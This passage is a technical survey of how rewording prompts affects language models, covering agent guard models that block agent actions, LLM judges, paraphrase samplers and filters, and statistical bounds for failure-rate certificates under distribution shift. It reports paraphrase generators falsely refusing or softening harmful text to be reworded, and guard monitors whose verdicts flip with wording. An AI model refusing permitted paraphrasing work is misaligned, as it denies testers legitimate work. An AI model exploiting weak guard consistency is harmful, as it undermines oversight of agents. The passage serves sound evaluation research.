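Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) dealt with noise more carefully in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. An agent guard is a model that reads a user's request and the record of what an AI agent has done so far, then decides whether to block the agent's next action. The study tested 19 guards on 1,220 recorded steps from 58 different user instructions, rewording only the instruction and leaving the rest of the record unchanged. Each instruction had six English rewordings. One contained typing errors, a language model wrote four in different styles, and a person wrote the other.

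They also included a placebo, which added a space at the end of the instruction and replaced any double spaces with single ones. If the wording matters, verdicts should flip more often after a rewording than after the placebo.

The results for gpt-oss-120b show why this control is needed. This guard changed 12.7% of its verdicts after the placebo and between 12.4% and 14.9% after a rewording, so rewording added only about half a percentage point on average. Without the placebo, about one verdict in eight would seem to depend on how the user phrases the request.

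No general-purpose guard exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.4 points on average over the six rewordings. Two of the four guards built for this job exceeded theirs by more, ShieldAgent by 3.5 points and AgentDoG by 1.8. Translating the instruction usually had a larger effect than rewording it. ShieldAgent, for example, averaged 7.7 points above placebo over five languages.

There are some reasons not to read this as proof that guards can cope with paraphrases.

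- The instruction is a small part of what a guard reads. In about 60% of the steps, the agent's own record already repeated most of the instruction's content words. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard, gave the same verdicts on the original wording when the instruction was missing altogether. No paraphrase could have moved it, so its near-perfect consistency says nothing about how well it would handle rewordings that it had to rely on.
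- The average hides differences between styles. A polite, wordy style made Nemotron 3 Nano 4B block 4.8 points fewer harmless actions, and made Qwen 3.5 9B block 3.0 points more.
- The rewordings come from only 58 instructions. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat steps from different agent runs as separate evidence even when the runs share an instruction.

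Subtracting the placebo isolates the effect of wording, but a company using gpt-oss-120b as a guard still gets a different verdict on roughly one step in eight when a user rewords the request. The subtraction also removes some flips that aren't random. TS-Guard, one of the purpose-built guards, always chose its most probable next word, yet it flipped 4.5% of its verdicts after the placebo. Most of those flips were probably real reactions to a trivial change in the text.

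A study of medical advice also reports that rewording has little effect. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, asked models to choose between two defensible treatments in 50 ethical dilemmas, such as whether to keep a very premature baby on a ventilator. They isolated the ethically important phrases, such as a patient's stated wishes, and reworded them one at a time, with changes ranging from light (about 20% of the words) to complete. Three models answered every version ten times at a temperature of 1.

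When the text stayed the same, 3% of the answers differed from the model's usual choice. With paraphrases, the average stayed below 9% at every level of rewording, and the results did not differ significantly from the identical reruns ($p = 0.58$). Reversing the meaning of a phrase, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other, raised the average to 23%.

That test doesn't rule out an effect of paraphrasing, because it compares ranks and can miss a few versions that flip often when most never flip. Chandak and colleagues also found a small but statistically significant tendency for heavier rewording to cause more flips. Their figures allow for an effect of up to about 6 points, compared with 20 points for reversing the meaning. However, they used the same reruns both to define each model's usual choice and to measure departures from it, which makes the 3% baseline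 a little too low and so makes paraphrasing look slightly more influential than it is. It seems reasonable to conclude that rewording a single phrase has a small effect on these decisions, which the experiment can't distinguish from no effect.

### Why the studies disagree

Decoding noise is part of the explanation, since the guard study separated it from the effect of wording and *OpenSafeIntent* didn't. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues found none in the safety verdicts of the two models they checked and still found failures that appeared only in some forms.

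AI judges also grade less consistently when their instructions are reworded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) asked five models to grade texts using five wordings of each set of instructions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when they repeated identical instructions at a temperature close to 0, but averaged 0.40 across the five wordings. Human graders given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

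However, when Subasic and colleagues repeated identical instructions at a temperature of 0.7, kappa was 0.39. Random sampling alone caused as much disagreement at that setting as rewording did at a temperature near 0. Comparing paraphrases at the temperatures products normally use therefore means little unless identical instructions are also rerun at the same temperature.

Consistency also depends on the task, as results for gpt-oss-120b, which several of these studies tested, show. As an agent guard, it changed its decision about half a point more often after a rewording than after the placebo. On MMLU, it lost 2.4 points when Kostić and colleagues rearranged the sentences and 9.7 when they substituted synonyms. Its kappa across wordings was 0.85 when it judged whether answers were correct, nearly as high as for identical reruns, but only 0.16 when it judged the general quality of a conversation.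 These differences occur within one model, so the age of the models can't be the main reason for the conflicting results.

Three features of the tasks probably contribute to this.

The studies differ in how much of the input they reword. Chandak and colleagues reworded one phrase in a long case description, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded an instruction that the surrounding record often repeated. *Same Question, Different Answers* reworded the entire question. Subasic and colleagues reworded the grading instructions, which can make a judge stricter or more lenient on every text it grades.

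Consistency depends partly on how close the model is to a decision boundary. GPT-4.1 gets most GSM8K problems right by a wide margin, and its original and majority verdicts differed on only 3.1% of the problems. They differed on 13.9% of SimpleQA questions, which cover obscure facts that the model can often only partly recall. Dual-use requests and vague standards such as "quality" also put many cases near a boundary.

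Measured consistency depends partly on how finely the study divides the answers. A doctor's choice between two treatments can change only to the other treatment. On a ten-point scale, kappa counts even a 7 and an 8 as a disagreement, and judges using such a scale to rate open-ended replies had an average agreement of only 0.28.

How studies add up failures may matter just as much. The guard study reports an average per rewording, while the most striking safety figures pool failures across rewordings. Suppose a guard flips on an extra 1.4% of steps for each of six rewordings. The total share of steps affected is 1.4% if the same steps flip every time, but 8.4% if different steps flip each time. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, between 5.4% and 13.0% of requests were safe in the original wording but unsafe in at least one of four other forms, an average of at least 1.4 to 3.3 points per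 form. The two results are therefore closer than "at most 1.4 points" and "up to 13%" suggest, although the guard study counts all flips and Zhou and colleagues count only flips from safe to unsafe.

Both ways of counting are valid, but readers can't compare a pooled figure with an average, or with a pooled figure based on a different number of wordings.

### Do newer models do better?

More capable models are probably more consistent on some tasks, but the evidence is indirect. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, larger versions of Qwen 3 were more consistent than smaller ones, and averaged across sizes, the models were more consistent when they reasoned at length before answering. Capable models were also the most consistent when used as guards. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict on 1.7% of steps after the placebo and on 1.9% to 2.9% after the various rewordings.

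Other results are less encouraging. Kostić and colleagues found no general link between model size and robustness, and GPT-5-mini's score fell 9.3 points on their synonym version of MMLU. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4's replies to paraphrases of the same dual-use request varied much less in usefulness when they excluded unsafe replies, which suggests that much of the variation came from some replies being safe and others unsafe.

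Most of these models now have successors:

- *Same Question, Different Answers* tests GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. All of them are at least a generation old.
- The same is true of the five models that Zhou and colleagues tested, which were two versions of GPT-4o, two of Gemini 2.5, and DeepSeek-V3.
- Lunardi and colleagues used still older models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.
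- GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from *OpenSafeIntent* also have successors, as do GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models in the clinical paraphrase test.

The guard study tests the most recent models, but none of the studies includes the strongest models available in December 2026. The studies also don't measure progress directly, which would require testing old and new models from one developer on the same paraphrases with the same control for noise.

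Replacing a model can change more answers than rewording the prompt does. Chandak and colleagues reran their 50 original dilemmas, with the wording unchanged, on GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.2. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of them (12%).

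## How much does the result depend on how the paraphrases are produced?

Suppose a model fails on 40% of rewordings in the passive voice and on 0.1% of all others. If 1% of a sampler's paraphrases are passive, the failure rate is

$$0.01 \times 40\% + 0.99 \times 0.1\% \approx 0.5\%.$$

If 20% of the paraphrases are passive, the failure rate is 8.1%. Testers using these two samplers could each draw thousands of paraphrases, count the failures correctly and issue a valid certificate. Their results don't contradict each other, because they concern different distributions. Larger samples would make each figure more precise but wouldn't bring the two closer together.

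More generally, if a share $w_k$ of the paraphrases belongs to type $k$, and the model fails on a share $p_k$ of that type, then

$$p = \sum_k w_k\, p_k.$$

The sampler determines the shares $w_k$, and the tester often doesn't know them. In this example, the failure rate exceeds 1% once passives make up more than about 2.3% of the paraphrases.

### Five kinds of rewording

In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) present AUGMENT, a system that controls the type of each paraphrase. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 separate instructions for each of five types, and annotators judged 4,452 of the resulting paraphrases. A valid paraphrase had to follow the instructions, keep the meaning and sound natural. The last two columns below combine the share of invalid paraphrases with the annotators' reasons for rejecting them.

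| Type and example | Valid, GPT-4o | Valid, DeepSeek | Meaning changed, GPT-4o | Meaning changed, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions ("results of" to "results for") | 82% | 65% | 2% | 2% |
| Synonyms ("bought" to "acquired") | 77% | 62% | 9% | 20% |
| Voice ("Pat loves Chris" to "Chris is loved by Pat") | 33% | 39% | 21% | 11% |
| Formal style ("I got" to "I have received") | 92% | 89% | 2% | 4% |
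| African American English ("They are walking" to "They walking") | 72% | 76% | 0% | 1% |

Neither generator was more faithful overall. DeepSeek changed the meaning about twice as often as GPT-4o when substituting synonyms, but the reverse was true for changes of voice. They also differed in how much they rewrote. For dialect, GPT-4o changed about 5% of the words in a sentence and DeepSeek changed 22%. The figures for synonyms are rough, because the two main annotators agreed only slightly better than chance on which synonym paraphrases were valid.

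Chataigner and colleagues then tested nine models with up to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, MPT, Falcon and Gemma 3 families. They used BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and eight subjects from MMLU. For comparison, they also asked both generators for paraphrases without specifying a type. Whether or not the type was specified, paraphrasing changed no model's average accuracy by more than 1.8% on BBQ or 3.8% on MMLU, relative to its original score.

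The changes were larger when they separated the results by type and subject. For Gemma 3 12B, the most accurate of the nine models, changing the voice lowered accuracy by 7.3% on BBQ questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on those about sexual orientation. The same change lowered accuracy by nearly 12% on MMLU's abstract algebra questions. Unrestricted paraphrasing and rewriting in a specific style sometimes had opposite effects. On Global Facts, another MMLU subject, unrestricted paraphrasing raised accuracy by 2.4%, while formal style lowered it by 4.4%.

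In one BBQ item, two people come into a lawyer's office, one of them in a wheelchair, and the question is who was unable to understand the discussion. Gemma correctly answered that the original text didn't give enough information to tell. When the paraphrase read "the lawyer's office was entered by two people", Gemma chose the man in the wheelchair.

The algebra result is weaker evidence than the BBQ results. MMLU has 100 test questions in abstract algebra, so a 12% relative fall amounts to at most a dozen answers. Across all MMLU subjects, two of the 45 combinations of model and paraphrase type showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, about what chance would produce. On BBQ, 16 of 45 did, including all five types for Gemma 3 12B. These tests detect only a consistent rise or fall in accuracy, so they can miss changes that cancel out when some answers become correct and others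 become wrong.

Faulty paraphrases also affect the results for voice. Annotators judged only 43% of the voice changes that passed AUGMENT's automatic filters to be valid. When no paraphrase of a sentence passed, Chataigner and colleagues used the original sentence. This dilutes any effect of rewording, and a certificate based on such a sampler would partly cover text that had not been reworded.

The unrestricted paraphrases were mostly formal rewrites and synonym swaps, with fewer changes of voice and very few changes of preposition. The filters that classified them make many mistakes, but the imbalance suggests that a sampler told only to "paraphrase" may produce few passives. On paraphrases from such a sampler, the model in the opening example would have a failure rate close to 0.5%.

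### Generator, instructions and temperature

A generator that changes the meaning of questions tends to inflate the measured failure rate. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) checked 50 paraphrased science questions from each of three models. GPT-OSS 20B kept the meaning in 96% of cases, Qwen3 4B in 78% and Gemma 3 27B in 62%. If a model answered every faithful paraphrase correctly and every unfaithful one incorrectly, its measured failure rate would be 4%, 22% or 38%, depending only on the generator. Checking for fluency would not reveal the problem, since at least 94% of each generator's questions read fluently.

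A generator could also make the test too easy if it writes in a style that the tested model handles well. The risk seems greatest when the tested model also writes the paraphrases, so Chataigner and colleagues excluded their generators from the tested models. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, GPT-4.1-mini both wrote the paraphrases and was tested on them. It gained no obvious advantage, at least in mathematics. On GSM8K, its average accuracy across wordings was 5.3 points below its original score, a larger drop than GPT-4.1's or GPT-4o's.

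Training the generator also changes the distribution of paraphrases. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a paraphraser with feedback from a question-answering model. Rewarding wordings that the model gets wrong would raise the failure rate, and rewarding those it gets right would lower it.

Paraphrasing can change meaning in ways that are easy to miss, such as making a claim more or less certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured whether paraphrases express the same degree of certainty as the original. One radiology report described lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, but a paraphrase by Qwen3 8B described it as the explanation. Across five generators, between 37.5% and 64% of paraphrased scientific findings were more or less certain than the originals. Most of the generators raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

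These rates depend on a language model's judgement of certainty, and people agree only weakly with each other when they judge it. But the model matched the consensus of human raters better than the average rater did, so the problem is probably real, even if its exact size is uncertain.

Paraphrases that change the meaning of the original text can bias a failure rate in either direction. If a paraphrase turns a possible tumour into a definite one, a model that rightly changes its advice will seem inconsistent. But a model that handles tentative findings badly may do better on the paraphrases, because they remove the uncertainty.

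More careful instructions prevent only some distortions. When Belem and colleagues told the generators to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same certainty, the share of distorted scientific paraphrases fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the overall bias disappeared, but most of the individual errors remained.

At a temperature of 0, repeated calls return nearly identical text, so 299 draws may test little more than one wording. The failure rate could then be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on how the model handles that wording. A higher temperature adds variety, including unusual wordings that are more likely to cause failures. Belem and colleagues found 9% to 20% more distortion of certainty at a temperature of 0 than at their usual setting of 1, so a higher temperature does not necessarily add errors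 of meaning.

Paraphrasing the paraphrases, which some testers might do for variety, made the drift worse in medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five.

### A missing request to reconsider

People make similar mistakes when they prepare paraphrases by hand. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied whether models keep a correct answer when a user objects. They prepared five wordings for each of four kinds of objection, such as plain doubt or an appeal to other people's opinions.

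With the original wordings, models abandoned their answer without giving a new one in 0.9% of cases. With three of the four alternative wordings, the rate was 25% to 30%. Those three had dropped an explicit request to reconsider or double-check, and without it the models often responded to the objection itself. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends. The judge counted such replies as abandoned answers. In a second round of grading, they made up 50% to 99% of the apparent abandonments, depending on the model.

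The alternatives may have been valid paraphrases. "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and "That doesn't sound right to me" express nearly the same doubt, and real users surely send both. An entailment filter might reject the pair because only one contains a question, while a human annotator might accept it. Even with a perfect judge of paraphrases, the abandonment rate would depend on how many users ask the model to check.

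Relying on one wording is no safer. In an earlier study that used one sentence for each type of objection, Aamir and Bin Adil found that emotional objections made Llama-3.2-1B switch to a wrong answer much more often than plain ones did. With five wordings of each type, the difference disappeared. On 30 questions the model switched only after the emotional objection, and on 35 it switched only after the plain one.

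### Too loose or too strict

A filter may remove unusual but faithful wordings along with the faulty ones. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidates:

| Candidates | Number | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, ordinary wording | 900 | 9 |
| Faithful, unusual wording | 60 | 12 |
| Changed meaning | 40 | 36 |

The true failure rate on faithful paraphrases is 21 in 960, or 2.2%. With no filter, the tester would measure 5.7%. A strict filter that kept only the ordinary wordings would give 1.0%. A filter that kept half of the unusual wordings and a quarter of the changed ones would give about 2.6%. This is close to the true rate only because the error from dropping unusual wordings nearly cancels the error from keeping changed ones.

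AUGMENT's filters accepted some bad paraphrases and rejected some good ones. One filter uses a small language model, GPT-Neo, to reject paraphrases that are much less predictable than the original. It rejected a sentence in which a heated argument became a dispute "turning quite fiery", although the annotators had accepted it. For African American English, this filter reduced agreement with the annotators more than any other, perhaps because GPT-Neo is biased against features of the dialect. A certificate that relies on such a filter could leave out many speakers of the dialect.

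Similarity filters can raise or lower the failure rate. A minimum similarity removes distant rewordings, which probably cause more failures. The word-overlap filter in *Same Question, Different Answers* instead removes near-copies of the original, on which the model is most likely to behave as before. The study then requires the original and the paraphrase to each follow from the other. It describes the resulting set as a conservative lower bound on the variety of real language. That may be true, but the set's failure rate isn't necessarily a lower bound on the rate in real use, since many users may send something close to the original.

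In some cases the choice of filter hardly matters. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested a medical model that answers questions about images. Paraphrases flipped 114 of its 861 predictions, and only ten of these flips came from paraphrases that reversed the question or changed its clinical meaning. Filtering those out would have lowered the flip rate only slightly.

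A tester can avoid much of the dilemma by filtering lightly and having people check only the paraphrases on which the model failed. In the example above, they would check 57 texts, discard the 36 with changed meanings and keep 21 real failures in 1,000 draws. *Hallucination-R1* similarly counts a failure only if the paraphrase is equivalent to the original and the answer is wrong. The reviewers shouldn't know which paraphrases caused failures, or they may be too ready to decide that the meaning changed. Mixing in paraphrases that the model handled correctly would help conceal this.

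### Text that a generator won't repeat

Safety tests need paraphrases of offensive or dangerous text, and some generators refuse to write them. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to remove the toxicity from hate speech while keeping its meaning. The models refused or added moral commentary in about 3% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They did so more often for more toxic text, and texts about nationality, religion or political ideology were overrepresented among the refusals.

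The missing paraphrases are therefore not a random selection. Leaving out the most toxic requests raises the failure rate if the tested model would also have refused them, because it removes easy passes, but lowers the rate if those are the requests the model handles worst. A program might also mistake the paraphrasing model's refusal for a paraphrase and send "Sorry, I cannot assist with that" to the tested model, which would almost certainly reply safely.

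Working around refusals also changes the sampler. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) chose GPT-4o mini over GPT-4o partly because it refused less often, then retried the refused texts with a different prompt, though some still failed. Im and colleagues translated English texts into Chinese, had the model rewrite them and translated the results back, which cut refusals from 11.78% to 1.09%. Zhou and colleagues also used translation to produce the plain paraphrases in their safety tests. The translation system then affects the wording of every paraphrase, including those of harmless text.

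A generator may soften text even when it doesn't refuse to paraphrase it. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions. It refused only 232 of 70,041 requests, but experts found the paraphrases much milder. On a four-level scale from polite to taboo, the taboo sentences dropped by 1.7 levels on average and the derogatory ones by 0.9. In one paraphrase, "individual" replaced a homophobic slur.

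Softened paraphrases could make a hate-speech detector look worse than it is, because texts that are no longer hateful would count as misses when the detector doesn't flag them. If a chatbot tends to refuse harmless questions containing a slur, softening the questions would hide that problem. Counting how often the paraphraser refuses wouldn't reveal either effect.

### The same pattern with three generators

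Some results don't depend heavily on the generator. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained English and Spanish models on the same documents, translated for the Spanish models. The models should have learned the same facts, but the smallest English model scored 2.3 points higher than its Spanish counterpart on a test of school science. Their scoring method, ParaEval, reduced the gap to 0.3 points. It gives each answer option several wordings and uses only the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

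Janeiro and colleagues used Claude to write the paraphrases in their main experiments. When they used Gemini or GPT instead, the gaps shrank in the same way. This is good evidence that their conclusion doesn't depend on Claude's style.

It is weaker evidence that the three generators would produce the same failure rate. ParaEval rewords the answer options, not the questions, and needs only one wording of each option that suits the model. A failure rate depends on how often each wording appears, including the bad ones. When Janeiro and colleagues averaged over the wordings instead of taking the best, the 0.3-point gap became 4.8 points. The exact result could therefore vary between generators even where the general pattern holds, and a certificate with a 1% limit depends on the exact result.

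### What a certificate should disclose

Interpretability research has a similar problem. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied automated scores for how understandable the features inside a model are. Choices such as which texts to sample and which model writes the explanations accounted for more of the variation in scores than the designs that researchers use the scores to compare. They propose a minimum reporting checklist. For a paraphrase certificate, a similar list could include:

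- the generator's exact version and its temperature and other settings;
- the full instructions, including any examples, and how many paraphrases each call requested;
- every filter, its threshold and the share of candidates it rejected, with some of the rejected texts;
- how often the generator refused, and what the tester did about it;
- how many paraphrases people checked, and how many of those had changed the meaning;
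- the failure rate for each recognisable type of paraphrase.

The failure rates by type are particularly useful because readers can weight them to match their own text. A hospital whose staff often write in the passive could recalculate the model's 0.5% failure rate using its own mix of paraphrase types.

Testers should also keep the sampled texts, because the company behind a commercial generator may withdraw it, and then nobody could sample from it again. If the tester doesn't want to publish the texts, an auditor could hold them.

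### Comparing a sampler with private logs

Even full disclosure of how the paraphrases were produced doesn't show whether they resemble the use distribution, the wordings that real users send. The best evidence is in user logs, which companies generally keep private. Chataigner and colleagues cite privacy as a reason for basing their five types on linguistic research instead. That research can show that people use a dialect or a formal style, but not how often they do so with a particular chatbot.

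A company could internally compare its logs with the sampler's paraphrases and publish only summary figures, such as how many messages use the passive voice, contain misspellings or are very short. This would catch large mismatches without revealing anyone's messages. But the paraphrases might match the logs on every published feature and still differ on another that affects the model.

A broader check is to train a classifier to distinguish sampled paraphrases from real messages. If it succeeds, the distributions differ, but they may differ enough to matter even if it fails. Suppose 3% of users' messages are passive, compared with 1% of the sampler's, and the two are otherwise identical. Given equal numbers of each, no classifier could be right more than 51% of the time. Yet the model from the opening example would fail on 1.3% of the users' messages and only 0.5% of the sampler's. It is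 possible to calculate a bound on how much a failure rate rises after a shift of known size, but someone has to measure the shift first.

Logs also aren't sorted into groups of paraphrases. For a common question such as "Are you a robot?", a company could collect hundreds of real wordings. For most questions it would find only one or two, so it would have to assume that the wording of rare questions varies in the same ways as the wording of common ones.

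A company with suitable logs could skip the paraphrase sampler and test the model on randomly chosen real messages. The resulting bound would apply directly to users from the period the logs cover, though outsiders would need an auditor with access to the logs to confirm it. Before launch, a new product has no logs, so its developers can only assume that their sampler's paraphrases resemble what users will write.

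## Does the guarantee survive a change in the distribution of paraphrases?

Suppose a tester draws 2,995 paraphrases from a sampler and the chatbot handles all of them correctly. With 95% confidence, its failure rate on that sampler is at most 0.1%. Real users then send other wordings, or the same wordings in other proportions. Let $P$ be the tested distribution, $Q$ the distribution in use, and $F$ the set of wordings on which the chatbot fails. The test gives an upper bound on $p = P(F)$, but the failure rate users experience is $q = Q(F)$.

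If we know nothing about how $Q$ relates to $P$, $q$ could be anything from 0% to 100%. A bound on the difference between the two distributions can give a bound on $q$, and there are several ways to measure that difference. In the examples below, $p$ is exactly 0.1%.

### Three bounds on the new failure rate

Suppose first that $Q$ never makes any text more than $M$ times as likely as $P$ does. This applies to each text in $F$, so adding up their probabilities gives

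$$q = \sum_{x \in F} Q(x) \;\le\; \sum_{x \in F} M\,P(x) = Mp.$$

With $M = 10$, the failure rate in use is at most 1%.

The total variation distance $t$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of texts. Since $F$ is such a set, $q - p \le t$, and so

$$q \le p + t.$$

With $t = 0.05$, the bound is 5.1%. The chatbot reaches it if $Q$ moves 5% of the probability from wordings on which it succeeds to wordings on which it fails. The bound also holds if the chatbot fails on a wording only some of the time, because *ThinkSafe* (2026) proves that $t$ limits the change in the average of any score between 0 and 1.

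The Hellinger distance $H$ compares the square roots of the probabilities:

$$H^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \left(\sqrt{P(x)} - \sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2 = 1 - \sum_x \sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no texts in common. To get a bound, split the last sum into failures and successes. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the failures contribute at most $\sqrt{pq}$ and the successes at most $\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}$. Therefore

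$$\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)} \;\ge\; 1 - H^2.$$

If $H^2 = 0.05$, the left side must be at least 0.95. With $p = 0.1\%$, this means $q$ can be at most about 11.7%. A squared Hellinger distance of 0.05 can be a much larger shift than a total variation distance of 0.05, because it allows $t$ up to 0.31.

Further testing can show that $p$ is lower, but this helps much more with the first bound than with the other two.

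| Known limit on the shift | $p = 0.1\%$ | $p = 0.01\%$ | $p = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M = 10$ | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| $t = 0.05$ | 5.1% | 5.01% | 5% |
| $H^2 = 0.05$ | 11.7% | 10.4% | 9.75% |

The last two measures give a limit of 5% or nearly 10% even for a chatbot that never fails under $P$, because $Q$ may produce texts that $P$ never does.

The bounds can be loose. For the model that fails on 40% of passive wordings and 0.1% of others, raising the share of passives from 1% to 20% raised the failure rate from 0.5% to 8.1%. If nothing else changes, $M = 20$, $t = 0.19$ and $H^2 \approx 0.065$. The corresponding upper bounds on the new failure rate are 10%, 19.5% and 17.7%. All three are valid, but only the first is close to 8.1%.

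The limit also depends on the direction of the change. Suppose a filter rejects 3% of a generator's candidates. Filtering shifts the distribution by a total variation distance of exactly 0.03, as *ThinkSafe* also shows. If the tester certified the unfiltered generator at 0.1% and the company then adds the filter, each surviving text becomes at most $1/0.97$ times as likely, so the new limit is 0.103%. If the tester certified the filtered version and the company then removes the filter, the rejected texts go from zero to positive probability. No finite $M$ covers that change, so the best limit is $p + t$, or 3.1%.

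### A certificate for distributions nobody has sampled

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, turned the Hellinger bound into a certificate that a tester can compute from a finite sample. They treat the square roots of the probabilities as vectors and derive the bound from the inner products between them. For a pass-or-fail test, writing $h$ for the largest permitted value of $H^2$, their formula is

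$$q \le p + 2(1-h)\sqrt{h(2-h)\,p(1-p)} + h(2-h)(1-2p).$$

It is the solution of the inequality above for $q$. In the running example the three terms are 0.1%, 1.9% and 9.7%.

The method needs only the model's losses on a sample from $P$ and a maximum possible loss. Earlier certificates of this kind required the model to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the input have limited effects, which is hard to establish for a large network. Weber and colleagues replace the unknown average and variance of the loss with upper limits calculated from the sample. With these limits, 2,995 passing draws give a bound of about 15% at 95% confidence. A tester with pass-or-fail results can lower the bound to 11.7% by putting the exact binomial limit of 0.1% into the formula. The certificate would read: "With 95% confidence, this chatbot fails on at most 11.7% of texts from any distribution within a squared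 Hellinger distance of 0.05 from this sampler."

Weber and colleagues computed certificates for large image classifiers and for two language models, one that rated reviews and one that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They also checked the bound on shifts they created. In one test, a classifier learned to sort handwritten digits into two groups by colour, and they swapped the colours of some digits. At $H^2 = 0.05$, 9.75% of the digits have swapped colours. If the classifier is always right on the original colours and always wrong on the swapped ones, its failure rate is also 9.75%, exactly the limit in the table for $p = 0$. So the formula can't be improved without knowing more about the shift.

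In *C-RAG*, Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) applied a similar bound to a language model that looks up relevant examples before it writes. They measured how much its output differed from a reference text and reported that the bound stayed informative up to a Hellinger distance of 0.2, or $H^2 = 0.04$. They knew the distance because they created the shift themselves by changing the weights of the test examples.

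### What a tester would need to know about $Q$

The tester does not know the distance between the distribution of paraphrases tested and the distribution real users produce. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating this distance from data remains largely an open problem. When only the proportions of known categories change, the tester can easily calculate it from the old and new proportions, but there is no complete list of categories for the wording of text.

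The bound on $M$ is the most demanding condition because it has to hold for every text, including texts that appear in neither sample. Total variation is easier to estimate in principle, but not from samples alone. According to *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026), even testing whether two distributions over strings of $n$ binary symbols are identical can take on the order of $2^{n/2}$ samples, which is about $10^{15}$ for 100 symbols.

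The problem is much easier for two language models that reveal their next-token probabilities. The tester draws a text from $P$, calculates its probability under both models and records

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right).$$

The average of these values estimates $t$. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 texts are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, and about 74,000 to within half a point. A company could therefore measure the distance between two open paraphrase generators, but it couldn't do this for its users, because their next-token probabilities are unknown.

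Even then, the measured distance may be too large to be useful. Generators often differ in their support, the set of texts they can produce. One may choose each token from the 20 most probable options and another from the top 30, or one may never write swear words. If $Q$ can produce a text that $P$ can't, $M$ is infinite. So is relative entropy, another common measure of the difference between language models. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) has to assume that it is finite. Price and colleagues prefer total variation partly because it never exceeds 1.

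But for texts from different models, $t$ may be close to 1. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell which of two commercial chat models had written an answer. Depending on the pair, the classifiers were right 97.2% to 99.9% of the time. With equal numbers of texts from each model, the best possible accuracy is $(1+t)/2$, so $t$ must be at least 0.944 for every pair. If the failure rate on one model's texts is 0.1%, the upper limit on the failure rate for the other's is then at least 94.5%.

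These texts were answers to prompts. Paraphrases of a short question leave less room for style, so the distances between paraphrase generators may be smaller. They are probably still substantial, because *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that language models tend to shift a text towards their own style when they paraphrase it.

Classifiers can also miss most of the distance. Sun and colleagues compared two ways of decoding from the same model: always taking the most probable token, and sampling at random. Their classifier told the outputs apart with only 59.6% accuracy, which implies that $t$ is at least 0.19. The true value must be far higher for long answers, because the first method gives one fixed answer to each prompt and the second will almost never reproduce it word for word.

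A large distance also doesn't mean that the failure rate will change much. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, tested image classifiers on new styles of picture and on corrupted pictures. They measured each change by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far points have to move to turn one distribution into another. One unit was the distance to a distribution on which the classifier is always wrong, made by moving each point to its nearest misclassified neighbour. At 1.2 units the worst case is therefore total failure, but one classifier was still right on 75% to 90% of pictures, depending on the kind of change.

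It is often simpler to test again on a sample from $Q$, as *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* does. The distance bounds are for cases where the tester can't sample from $Q$, but the distance is usually unknown then too. The main exceptions are changes of known size, such as the filter that rejects 3% of candidates.

### How far away is certain failure?

Suppose the distribution in use, $Q$, is $P$ conditioned on $F$, so it contains only wordings that fail. Each failing wording is then $1/p$ times as likely as under $P$, and the failure rate is 100%.

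Relative entropy is the average, over texts drawn from $Q$, of $\ln(Q(x)/P(x))$, measured in nats. Here the ratio is $1/p$ for every text that $Q$ produces, so

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \ln\frac{1}{p} = \ln 1000 \approx 6.9 \text{ nats}.$$

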